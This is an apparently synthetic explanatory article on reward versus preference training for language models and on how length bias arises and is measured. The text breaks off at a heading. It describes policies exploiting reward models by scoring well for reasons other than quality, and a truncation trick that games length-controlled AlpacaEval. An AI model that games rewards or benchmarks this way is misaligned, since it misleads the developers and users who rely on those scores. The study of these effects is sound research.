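# Absolute rewards and pairwise preferences in language model alignment, and their effect on length bias

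## How language models are trained on rewards and preferences

Alignment is the part of training that adjusts a language model's answers to what people want. It comes after developers have trained the model to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) over a very large body of text. A model that has only had this first training continues text rather than answering questions. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, which continued the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was" with George W. Bush's name and then went on to executive orders, gambling law and the rights of plant breeders. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later training stages, gave only the name and the dates of his two terms.

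Aligning a language model requires feedback on its answers, and there are two basic ways to give it. A person or program can score a single answer, which yields an absolute reward, or compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one, which yields a pairwise preference. Two scores can be turned into a preference by picking the higher one, but training on rewards can still produce a different model than training on preferences. One suspected difference is the length of the models' answers.

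### Policy, reference policy and reward model

The best-known alignment method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert breaks into three steps. First, developers use example answers to train a language model to follow instructions. Second, they collect human judgements about answers and train another model, the reward model, to predict those judgements. Third, the language model generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable. RLHF is now only one part of what developers call post-training. A newer part, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, uses tasks where a program can check the answer and score it, for example by running code against a set of tests.

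In reinforcement learning, a policy is a rule for choosing actions, possibly at random. For a language model, the action is the whole answer, so the policy is the model's probability distribution $\pi(y\mid x)$ over answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. The probability of an answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. The reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a copy of the model from which alignment starts, usually the instruction-following model from the first step, and it stays fixed while training changes $\pi$.

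A reward model takes a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ and returns one number, $R(x,y)$. Developers often build it from the instruction-following model by replacing the final layer, which outputs token probabilities, with one that outputs a single value. This value is a proxy for human judgement, which would be too expensive to collect for every answer the policy generates. A policy that maximises the proxy without restraint will find answers that score well for reasons other than their quality.

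### The shared objective

Most alignment methods therefore aim at a compromise between a high reward and a small distance from the starting point:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]\;-\;\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the average reward of the answers that the policy generates. The second contains the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over the policy's own answers. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as the trained policy concentrates on answers that the reference policy would rarely give. The weight $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalizes this divergence, so smaller values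 permit larger changes from the reference policy.

*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. It keeps the policy's answers close to those the reward model was fitted to, because the reward model is accurate only on answers like those. It also preserves variety, since a policy trained only to maximize reward would collapse onto a few top-scoring answers.

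### The best possible policy, and the constant Z(x)

This objective has an exact solution. Gao, Chang and colleagues, who built on it in *REBEL* (2024), trace the solution to work by Ziebart and colleagues from 2008, well before anyone applied it to language models. For each prompt, the optimal policy is

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\Big),\qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{R(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

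For a fixed prompt, maximising the average of $R-\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ is the same as minimising the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})-R/\beta$. Since $R/\beta$ is the logarithm of $\exp(R/\beta)$, the two terms combine into $\log\big(\pi/(\pi_{\text{ref}}\exp(R/\beta))\big)$. The denominator does not generally sum to one, but dividing it by its sum, $Z(x)$, gives the probability distribution $\pi^*$ and leaves a separate term $-\log Z(x)$. The quantity to minimise is then $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)-\log Z(x)$. Since $Z(x)$ does not depend on the policy, and a KL divergence reaches its minimum of zero only when its two distributions are identical, the best policy is $\pi^*$.

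The optimal policy's probability for each answer is the reference policy's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the reward, then divided by the partition function $Z(x)$ so that the probabilities sum to one. $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt but not on the answer.

Suppose a prompt has only two possible answers. Answer A has a reward of 0.9 and a reference probability of 0.2, and answer B has a reward of 0.2 and a reference probability of 0.8. With $\beta=0.7$, the multipliers are about 3.62 and 1.33. Multiplying them by the reference probabilities gives 0.72 and 1.06, which sum to $Z(x)$, about 1.79. The optimal policy therefore gives A a probability of 0.40 and B 0.60. A's probability has doubled, but B is still more likely because the reference policy favoured it. With $\beta=0.1$, the same rewards raise A's probability above 99%.

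For a real language model, the sum in $Z(x)$ runs over every text the model could write. No one can compute it directly, and estimating it from samples takes a lot of computation, so the exact solution was hard to use for a long time.

### Two answers make the constant disappear

Taking logarithms and rearranging gives the reward in terms of the optimal policy:

$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

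If the constant were known, a developer could train the policy by ordinary regression, adjusting it until the right-hand side matched the score of each answer. The constant is not known. But it depends only on the prompt, so writing the equation for two answers to the same prompt and subtracting one from the other removes it:

$$R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y_2\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2\mid x)}$$

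In the two-answer example with $\beta=0.7$, the log-ratio term is about 0.49 for A and −0.21 for B. Both are below the true reward by the same amount, $\beta\log Z(x)\approx 0.41$. Subtracting one term from the other cancels this amount and leaves 0.70, the difference between the rewards. This cancellation is the technical reason so many simple alignment methods work on pairs.

A policy's implicit reward is the reward for which that policy would already be optimal, and it equals $\beta\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big)$. Researchers can compute it for any model, even one trained without an explicit reward model, and examine what it correlates with.

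Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding to a reward any amount that depends only on the prompt changes neither the optimal policy nor the difference in reward between two answers to that prompt. The implicit reward therefore recovers an original reward only up to an unknown shift for each prompt. It can be used to compare two answers to the same prompt, but pooling implicit rewards across prompts mixes in these shifts.

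### From the Bradley–Terry model to the DPO loss

Human comparisons supply no reward differences, only winners. To get from one to the other, researchers need an assumption about how winners come about. The usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons in general (the Elo ratings of chess players use the same mathematics). Each answer has a hidden reward, and the probability that a judge picks $y_1$ over $y_2$ depends only on the difference:

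$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(u)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-u}}$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any difference in reward into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give 50%. Rewards of 0.9 and 0.2 give $\sigma(0.7)$, or about 67%, so under this model a judge would choose the worse answer about a third of the time. The model also cannot represent circular preferences, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, although Gao and colleagues describe them as frequent in practice.

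In classic RLHF, developers first use the Bradley–Terry model to fit the reward model, choosing the parameters that make the recorded preferences most probable. They then train the policy using the reward model's scores. Rafailov and colleagues merged these two stages in a method they named Direct Preference Optimization (DPO).

1. Start from the Bradley–Terry probability, which contains the rewards only as a difference.
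2. Replace that difference by the difference of log-ratios from the previous subsection. The partition function has already dropped out, so the preference probability now depends on the optimal policy and the reference policy alone.
3. Put the trainable policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of the unknown $\pi^*$, and choose its parameters $\theta$ to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible.

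Write $y_w$ for the preferred answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one, and $\hat r_w$ and $\hat r_l$ for their implicit rewards under the trainable policy, that is, $\beta$ times the log-ratio of $\pi_\theta$ to $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ for each answer. The third step then means minimising, on average over the recorded preferences,

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(\hat r_w-\hat r_l)\big]$$

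The loss is small when the preferred answer's implicit reward is well above the rejected one's. Each training step raises the probability of $y_w$ and lowers that of $y_l$, with a weight of $\sigma(\hat r_l-\hat r_w)$. The weight starts at one half, because the trained policy initially equals the reference policy and both implicit rewards are zero. It then shrinks as the policy learns to rank the pair correctly, and grows if the policy ranks the pair incorrectly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed the weight, the model could degenerate.

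DPO needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training, and its first results were good. On summaries of Reddit posts, GPT-4, used as a judge, rated DPO's output above human-written summaries about 61% of the time, compared with 57% for a policy trained with classic reinforcement learning. Human raters who compared the two methods directly chose DPO's summaries in 58% of cases. These early tests were modest in scale, with models of at most 6 billion parameters, but the method spread quickly.

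### Three signals from the same two answers

This section uses the earlier answers A and B, scored 0.9 and 0.2, but no longer assumes that they are the only possible answers. A developer can use their scores for training in three ways.

- **Two absolute rewards.** The data contain A with the number 0.9 and, as a separate example, B with the number 0.2. Neither example refers to the other.
- **A graded pair.** One example contains both answers and the difference between their rewards, 0.7.
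- **A binary preference.** One example contains both answers and a label that marks A as the better one.

Converting absolute scores to graded pairs, and then to binary preferences, loses information at each step. Scores of 0.8 and 0.1 would have produced the same graded pair, and scores of 0.9 and 0.89 would have produced the same binary preference.

Whether a training example holds one answer or two (pointwise or pairwise) is separate from whether its signal is graded or binary, and all four combinations exist. REBEL, the method of Gao and colleagues, trains on graded pairs. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, train on single answers, each labeled only as desirable or undesirable. They split each preference pair into one desirable and one undesirable example, and report that their method matched or exceeded DPO on models from 1 to 30 billion parameters. However, Matrenok, Moalla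 and Gulcehre (2025), in *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization*, cite a later comparison in which KTO performed worse than DPO. Their own method, QRPO, trains on single answers with graded scores.

| | Graded signal | Binary signal |
|---|---|---|
| **One answer per example** | A: 0.9; B: 0.2 (QRPO) | A: desirable; B: undesirable (KTO) |
| **Two answers per example** | A exceeds B by 0.7 (REBEL) | A is better than B (DPO) |

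The methods also differ in their loss functions. REBEL and QRPO use a squared error, which is smallest when the policy reproduces a particular number, while DPO uses the logistic loss above. Comparing DPO with QRPO therefore changes three things at once: the number of answers per example, the detail of the signal and the loss. REBEL is a useful middle case because it uses pairs of answers like DPO, but a detailed signal and squared error like QRPO.

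"Absolute" also describes how a score is used to train the policy, regardless of where the score came from. A reward model fitted to human comparisons outputs one number per answer, and a developer can train on that number directly. But the Bradley–Terry model determines only the differences between rewards for answers to the same prompt, so the reward model could equally well have scored the two answers 5.9 and 5.2.

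### Fresh samples or existing data

The methods also differ in where their answers come from. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), long the standard algorithm for RLHF, and Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), draw fresh answers from the current policy throughout training and score each one. PPO needs an additional network, typically about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward, and it makes answers more probable when their reward exceeds that estimate. Instead of using that network, GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt (64 in the mathematics experiments of Shao and colleagues) and compares each reward with the group's average, so it also turns pointwise scores into relative ones. DPO, REBEL and QRPO rely on the equation between reward and optimal policy, which holds for any answer, whatever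 its source. They can therefore learn from fresh samples, but also from answers that the starting model generated before training (off-policy data) or that come from an existing dataset (offline data), which means they need less compute and are simpler to run. According to Matrenok and colleagues, methods of this kind could not make full use of absolute rewards before QRPO, so a developer with a good scoring model had to either accept the extra compute and complexity of PPO or GRPO or convert the scores into relative signals.

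Matrenok and colleagues report that the choice of training signal affects length bias, a dependence on answer length that quality does not justify. They used a reward model designed to resist this bias. Policies trained on binary preferences derived from its scores showed strong length bias, while policies trained on the scores themselves, or on differences between them, showed much less. They conjecture that the bias arises because the binary labels lose the reward signal.

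## What length bias is and how it is measured

Length bias is a dependence on answer length that answer quality does not justify. We can easily check whether a reward increases with the number of tokens in an answer, but checking whether the increase is justified is much harder because it requires an independent measure of quality.

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, give a formal definition of a spurious feature, and it applies to length. Write $R^*(x,y)$ for the true worth of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $|y|$ for the answer's length and $\phi(x,y)$ for its other features. Length is spurious if

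$$\mathbb{E}\big[R^*(x,y)\mid x,\ \phi(x,y),\ |y|\,\big]=\mathbb{E}\big[R^*(x,y)\mid x,\ \phi(x,y)\big]$$

That is, for someone who already knows the prompt and the other features, length adds no information about the answer's worth. A reward, judge or policy that responds to length anyway has length bias. The definition compares answers to the same prompt, so writing more about harder questions does not count as length bias. Whether length is informative also depends on which answers the averages run over.

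### Long answers, length slopes and judges' preferences

People use "length bias" for at least three observations: that a policy writes long answers on average, that a reward rises with length, and that a judge (a person or a language model) tends to pick the longer of two answers. One often leads to another. If judges favour longer answers, a reward model fitted to their preference labels gives longer answers higher scores, and a policy trained on those scores writes longer answers. But a policy can write longer answers for good reasons, and a policy that writes short answers can still have an implicit reward that rises with length.

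Suppose the reference policy gives one of four answers to a prompt, each with probability 0.25. The 100-token answer is wrong, and the other three are equally good. The table shows two policies that training might produce. With $\beta=1$, the implicit reward of an answer is $\log(p/0.25)$, where $p$ is its probability under the new policy.

| Answer length | Reference probability | Policy P: probability | Policy P: implicit reward | Policy Q: probability | Policy Q: implicit reward |
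|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens (wrong) | 0.25 | almost 0 | not in sample | 0.20 | −0.22 |
| 200 tokens | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 300 tokens | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 400 tokens | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.29 | almost 0 | not in sample |
| **Average length** | **250** | **300** | | **230** | |

Policy P no longer gives the wrong answer and favours none of the others. Its average length rises from 250 to 300 tokens, but the answers it writes all have the same implicit reward, so a line fitted to reward against length is flat. Policy Q almost never writes the 400-token answer, as might happen if a developer imposed a length limit, and its average length falls to 230 tokens. But among the answers it does write, it favours the longer ones, including the 300-token answer over the equally good 200-token one, so their implicit reward has a positive length slope.

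Matrenok and colleagues found a case that resembles policy Q. SimPO, a variant of DPO that divides an answer's log-probability by its length, produced shorter answers than DPO on average. But the implicit reward of those answers rose with length about as steeply as it did for DPO.

How often a judge picks the longer answer is a poor measure of its length bias, because the longer answer may be better. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) uses comparisons with known correct verdicts, and measures bias as the judge's accuracy when the longer answer is better minus its accuracy when the shorter answer is better. A judge that always picks the longer answer would have a bias of 100 percentage points, and one that is equally accurate in both cases would have none. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) instead measures how much more strongly model judges favour longer answers than human judges do.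 GPT-4o-mini exceeded the human level by 11.3 points and LLaMA-3.3-70B by 9.9, while two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4-mini, were about 2 points below it. This measure treats human preference as correct, so it cannot detect a length bias that people and models share.

### When a longer answer is better

Some questions need long answers, so ranking a complete proof above a one-line sketch is not length bias. Pooling many prompts can therefore produce a correlation between length and reward even when the reward is unbiased, which is a reason to compare answers to the same prompt. Even a single prompt may have no correct length. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) argues that the expected length is ill-defined for many queries and proposes stating the desired length in the instruction.

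Padding answers seems to be the simplest way to test whether a judge favors length itself. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2024) ran this test with GPT-4 as both writer and judge. Answers repeated three times in a row won less than half of their comparisons with GPT-4's standard answers. Answers full of broad, unrelated detail also lost. Answers GPT-4 wrote when asked to be comprehensive won more than half, and deliberately concise ones won far fewer.

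Hu and colleagues explain this by splitting an answer's perceived quality into two parts. "Desirability" covers properties that do not depend on length, such as correctness and consistency. "Information mass" is the amount of information in the answer, which they estimate with conditional entropy, a measure of the information a text contains beyond what the prompt already determines. On their account, length helps an answer mainly by adding information, and repetition fails because it adds none and makes the answer less consistent. The benefit has a limit. They had GPT-4 write answers in five length bands and compared them with its standard answers, which averaged 364 words. The win rate rose from 21% at about 146 words to 71% at about 708 words, then fell to 67% at about 913 words.

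The padding results show that the judge does not simply count words. They do not show how much of its preference for detailed answers is due to information, because the entropy measure rises with word count, and the concise and detailed answers differed in both entropy and word count.

Human readers can prefer detail too. Hu and colleagues asked 25 people who work in the technology industry to compare GPT-4's answers with the standard ones. The participants chose the concise answers in only 11% of cases and the detailed answers in 62%. A judge that agrees with these readers is responding to quality if they wanted the extra information, but if they were impressed by the look of a thorough answer, they have a length bias themselves. Lamparth and colleagues acknowledge that length affects quality through several mechanisms, that their definition may count length as relevant whenever it correlates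 with true worth, and that preference data alone cannot fully separate the causes. Whoever measures length bias therefore has to decide which benefits of a longer answer count as quality.

### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

AlpacaEval is a widely used benchmark in which a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, also GPT-4 Turbo. Its developers originally did not correct for length, because they had found that people also tend to prefer longer answers. But once the benchmark became a public leaderboard, models could rise in the ranking by giving longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) therefore estimates what a model's win rate against the baseline would be if both models' answers had the same length.

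1. For each instruction, the judge outputs a probability that the model's answer is better than the baseline's. The average of these probabilities is the ordinary win rate.
2. A logistic regression predicts the judge's preferences from three terms:

$$P(\text{model wins})=\sigma\Big(\theta+\varphi\tanh\!\big(\tfrac{\Delta}{s}\big)+\psi\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's general strength relative to the baseline, $\Delta$ is the difference in length between the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of instruction $x$ for the baseline. The coefficients $\varphi$ and $\psi$ set the influence of length and difficulty for the model. The tanh function levels off, so further increases in the length difference have a smaller effect.

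3. Setting $\Delta$ to zero removes the length term. The average of the remaining predictions over all instructions is the length-controlled win rate.

For a model with $\theta=0.2$ and $\varphi=1$, and without the difficulty term, the predicted chance of winning is 55% when its answer is as long as the baseline's and about 72% when its answer is one standard deviation longer.

The correction removed much of the benefit of asking a model to write more. When Dubois and colleagues instructed the baseline model to be concise or detailed, its ordinary win rate ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, while its length-controlled win rate ranged only from 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also improved agreement with Chatbot Arena, where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. Across 38 models, the rank correlation rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although a bootstrap test of the difference gave a p-value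 of 0.07, and the users' votes may themselves reward surface features.

The regression cannot separate padding from useful detail, because both add length. In the human study by Hu and colleagues, GPT-4's concise answers had a length-controlled win rate of 35%, compared with 11% among human readers and 16% for the uncorrected judge. Its detailed answers had a length-controlled win rate of 54%, compared with 62% among human readers. Dubois and colleagues partly intended this difference, because their metric predicts the win rate at equal length, while the human readers judged the answers as written. A length-controlled win rate therefore does not estimate how often people would choose a model's actual answers.

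The control is also incomplete. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* raised one model's length-controlled win rate from 23% to 29% by changing only the length requested. A developer could also cheat by truncating the answers on which a model does badly, so that the regression attributes the losses to their short length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the ordinary win rate was 3.7% but the length-controlled rate was 25.9%. Penalising large values of $\varphi$ lowered the length-controlled rate to 12.2%, still more than three times the ordinary rate.

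Hu and colleagues avoid the regression by comparing each answer with a baseline answer in the same 200-word length band. They used this method on TÜLU 2 models of three sizes, before and after DPO. DPO made the answers about 40% longer. It raised the ordinary win rate by 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 percentage points, and the length-matched rate by 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0. Most of the improvement therefore remained when answers were compared with baseline answers of similar length.

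Both methods correct the judge's verdicts. They do not measure whether the policy's own implicit reward rises with length, so a policy like Q in the table could still get a good length-controlled win rate.

### Length and reward in RLHF

In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) examined how much of the improvement from RLHF came from longer answers. They used PPO to train models based on Llama 7B in three settings, each with its own dataset. WebGPT contains 19,600 human comparisons of answers to open-ended questions, Stack contains 100,000 pairs of technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains 40,000 dialogue comparisons that a language model generated. PPO increased the average answer length from 100 to 230 tokens on WebGPT, from 203 to 257 on Stack and from 59 to 94 on RLCD.

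*A Long Way to Go: Investigating Length Correlations in RLHF* separates length from other improvements by sorting answers from before and after PPO into 20-token length bins and measuring how much the reward rose within each bin. The average gain within bins was only 2% of the total gain on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack, where answers were already close to the length limit before training. The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. In a second run, with three times the KL penalty and much less growth in length, the share was 15%.

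They then replaced the reward model with a formula based only on length, which gave its highest reward at a chosen target, 156 tokens on WebGPT. Language models simulating human annotators preferred the resulting answers to the starting model's 56% of the time on WebGPT, compared with 58% for ordinary PPO. On Stack and RLCD, the win rate was one percentage point higher with the length-only reward than with the learned one.

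Any preference for length among the simulated annotators does not fully explain the result. As a check, Singhal and colleagues took the longest of eight answers from the starting model. On WebGPT these averaged 141 tokens, compared with 118 for the policy trained on length alone, but won only 48% of comparisons. Removing the KL penalty from the length-only training lowered the win rate to 53% on WebGPT and from 64% to 51% on RLCD. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty discourages repetitive filler, so the policy has to reach the target length with more descriptive text. A reward for length alone can therefore improve content too.

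Singhal and colleagues traced most of the bias to the reward models. The preference data favoured longer answers only slightly. Always picking the longer answer would have matched the labels in 56% of pairs on WebGPT, 60% on Stack and 63% on RLCD. But when the reward models scored eight answers to the same prompt, the average correlation between length and score was 0.72 on WebGPT, 0.55 on Stack and 0.67 on RLCD. Balancing the training pairs by length did not reliably solve the problem. On WebGPT it eliminated the correlation but left the reward model barely more accurate than chance, and on RLCD the correlation was still 0.62. Balancing did work on Stack, where the policy trained with the balanced reward model wrote answers of 148 tokens, shorter than the starting model's, and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons.

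Singhal and colleagues also followed individual training pairs over several passes through the data, recording each time how far the reward model scored the preferred answer above the rejected one. This margin stayed near zero for most pairs, so the model had learned little from them. In most of the "easy" pairs, which had large positive margins, the preferred answer was longer. In pairs with large negative margins, the rejected answer was usually longer. The researchers concluded that a small set of easy, length-biased examples may dominate what a reward model learns.

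A further experiment only partly supports this explanation. Retraining the reward models on roughly half of the data, keeping the low-confidence pairs, reduced the correlation with length from 0.55 to 0.31 on Stack, but only from 0.72 to 0.67 on WebGPT. Accuracy fell in all three settings.

PPO trains on scores for single answers, so these results show that absolute rewards do not prevent length bias when the scores contain it. Correlations between length and score still occur in newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports rank correlations of 0.27 to 0.37 for models trained to have no length bias. A correlation of that size could be legitimate if the longer answers were better.

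### Length and implicit reward in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model for a policy to exploit, so it was unclear whether it would have the same problem. Park, Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, tested this with Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on two sets of human comparisons. In Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, the preferred answers averaged 79.6 in length and the rejected ones 75.7. In a set of summaries of Reddit posts, the averages were 37.9 and 35.2.

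Despite these small gaps, DPO produced answers about twice as long on average as those in the data, and smaller values of $\beta$ made them longer still. On the dialogues, most of the increase came within the first tenth of a pass through the training data. The win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at the same point. Park and colleagues suspect that DPO quickly learned the judge's bias toward longer answers and then failed to learn subtler features of the preferences.

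To measure length bias in the policy itself, they computed its implicit reward for a set of answers and fitted a line predicting that reward from answer length. The implicit reward had little or no relation to length on answers from the preference data. On answers that the trained policies wrote themselves, length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in implicit reward (a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68), so checking only the training data would have missed the bias. The pattern also held for policies trained with the length penalty that Park and colleagues added to DPO, even though those policies' answers were nearly the same length as the starting model's.

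Matrenok and colleagues adopted this method and refined the length measure. They standardised the length of each answer from the trained policy using the lengths of the reference policy's answers to the same prompt. An answer of 300 tokens then counts as long if the reference policy usually writes 150, and as short if it usually writes 600.

Standardising length does not remove the unknown shift $\beta\log Z(x)$ between the implicit rewards of different prompts. If training lengthens answers most on prompts where this constant is low, the pooled data can slope upwards even when the slope is zero within every prompt. The fitted line also does not control for quality, so a policy that favours better answers will show a positive slope wherever better answers tend to be longer.

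The choice of answers matters as well. Policy P in the table has a flat slope across the answers it writes. Across all four answers of the reference policy the slope is positive, because the wrong answer is both the shortest and the one that P avoids. This follows from a general identity:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}|y|-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}|y|=\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\!\Big(\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)},\,|y|\Big)$$

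The change in average length on a prompt equals the covariance between an answer's length and its probability ratio (its probability under the trained policy divided by its probability under the reference policy), computed over the reference policy's answers. The length slope can have a different sign from this change because researchers usually compute the slope from the logarithm of the ratio, on the trained policy's own answers.

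A positive slope on those answers can appear even when training has not affected length. For example, a reference policy might choose each word at random from two synonyms, while the trained policy always uses the first synonym but stops writing at the same points as before. Every word doubles the probability ratio, so an answer of $n$ words has an implicit reward of $\beta n\log 2$. The slope is steep, although the trained policy writes long answers exactly as often as the reference policy. A consistent change of style can have a similar effect in a real model, and the effect tends to grow as training moves the policy further from the reference policy. Differences in slope between two training methods are therefore easier to interpret when both policies are about equally far from the reference policy.

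## Reward models trained on ratings or on comparisons

Singhal and colleagues traced most of the length bias they found in RLHF to the reward models, so it matters whether developers train these models on ratings of single answers or on comparisons of two. Some developers believe ratings lead to less length bias. But there is little direct evidence for this, and a prominent model trained on ratings needed a separate correction for verbosity.

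### Two losses for the same network

Both kinds of training can use the same network. In regression training, the model predicts the rating $s$ of a single answer, and the loss is the squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{reg}}=\mathbb{E}\big[(R(x,y)-s)^2\big]$$

In Bradley–Terry training, the model scores both answers of a pair, and the loss depends on how far the preferred answer $y_w$ is ahead of the rejected answer $y_l$:

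$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{BT}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(R(x,y_w)-R(x,y_l)\big)\big]$$

The Bradley–Terry loss, like the DPO loss, depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant $c(x)$ to the scores of all answers to a prompt leaves it unchanged. Suppose annotators rated two answers 4 and 3. A model that scores them 4 and 3 has a regression loss of zero, while a model that scores them 9 and 8 has a squared error of 25 on each answer. The Bradley–Terry loss is about 0.31 for both models. The comparisons do not determine $c(x)$, which depends on the network's starting parameters and on how the network generalises from one prompt to another. So a good answer to one prompt can score lower than a bad answer to a different prompt.

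The best Bradley–Terry model in *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024) produced scores from −33.5 to 2.65 on RewardBench, a benchmark of 2,985 prompts that tests whether a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. An answer that scored −15 was as likely to be the better of its pair as the worse. The regression models' scores mostly stayed within the range of the ratings, 0 to 4, where 3 means "mostly helpful" for any prompt. A developer can therefore use a regression model to discard every answer below a fixed threshold, but can use a Bradley–Terry model only to choose among answers to the same prompt.

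The size of the score differences is also a matter of convention. *reward-lens* (2026), which presents a software library for studying reward models, reports that the typical score gap between better and worse answers is 4 to 10 units for one Skywork model and 0.02 to 0.10 for ArmoRM. Because the optimal policy depends on $R/\beta$, a value of $\beta$ that allows moderate changes to the policy with one model would be wrong by a factor of about 100 for the other.

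### Ratings and preferences for the same answers

A fair comparison of the two kinds of training requires ratings and preferences for the same answers, which Wang and colleagues, most of them at NVIDIA, collected. Usually three to five annotators saw each prompt with two answers. They rated each answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then chose the better one and marked it as slightly better, better or much better. The researchers instructed them to penalise irrelevant detail and to prefer the shorter answer when the two tied on everything else. After removing pairs with strong disagreement or no clear overall preference, the researchers had 7,118 left.

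They trained all their reward models from Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct, with these results:

| Training | Answers per example | Signal | RewardBench accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression on helpfulness | One | Graded | 93.0% |
| Regular Bradley–Terry | Two | Binary | 91.5% |
| Margin Bradley–Terry | Two | Graded | 91.5% |
| Scaled Bradley–Terry | Two | Graded | 92.7% |
| Regression, then scaled Bradley–Terry | One, then two | Graded | 93.7% |

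The margin and scaled versions both use the strength of the preference, $m$, which is 1, 2 or 3. The margin version subtracts $m$ from the score difference inside the logistic function, so the preferred answer needs a larger lead when the preference is stronger. The scaled version multiplies the whole loss by $m$, as if the pair occurred $m$ times in the data. Wang and colleagues point out that the margin version can give a correct ranking a high loss, which may push the model away from that ranking. If annotators marked an answer as much better ($m = 3$) and the model scores it one unit higher than the other, the loss is 2.13, against 0.94 for the scaled version.

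The regular and scaled versions use the same pairs and the same logistic function, so the scaled version's 1.2-point gain comes from using the strength of the preferences. Moving from scaled Bradley–Terry to regression changes the annotations, the loss and the number of answers per example, but adds only 0.3 points. Wang and colleagues concluded that the format of the data matters little as long as the training uses all the information in it. The smaller differences in the table are hard to interpret because sampling error alone is about half a point for an accuracy near 93% on 2,985 prompts, and because the researchers selected the reported version of each model partly by its RewardBench score.

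Combining ratings and comparisons worked best, which suggests that each contained information the other lacked. The difference between two helpfulness ratings correlated strongly with the stated preference (0.90), but when the ratings were equal, annotators still had a consistent preference in 45.5% of cases. On a five-point scale, two answers can both deserve a 3 even though one is better. When Wang and colleagues converted the ratings into pairs for the second stage of training, accuracy was 92.9%, no better than after the regression stage. It was 93.7% when they used preferences that annotators had given directly. A human comparison can therefore contain information that two ratings do not, but converting ratings into a comparison can only lose information.

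The study reported the average length of answers from policies trained on the data, but did not measure the length bias of the reward models. On MT-Bench, a benchmark of two-turn questions, the starting model averaged 1,729 characters per answer. DPO on the annotators' preferences reduced this to about 1,500, and DPO on pairs made from the ratings reduced it to 1,609. Training on binary preferences therefore does not always make answers longer, although the instruction to prefer the shorter answer in a tie may have contributed to the reduction.

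PPO with the best Bradley–Terry model produced answers of 1,843 characters, compared with 1,506 for PPO with an older regression model. The difference may not be due to the type of reward model, because the regression model was also weaker and only the Bradley–Terry run had two rounds of PPO. The longer Bradley–Terry answers also had a higher length-controlled win rate, 43.8% compared with 38.2%.

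### The claim in NVIDIA's Nemotron-4 report

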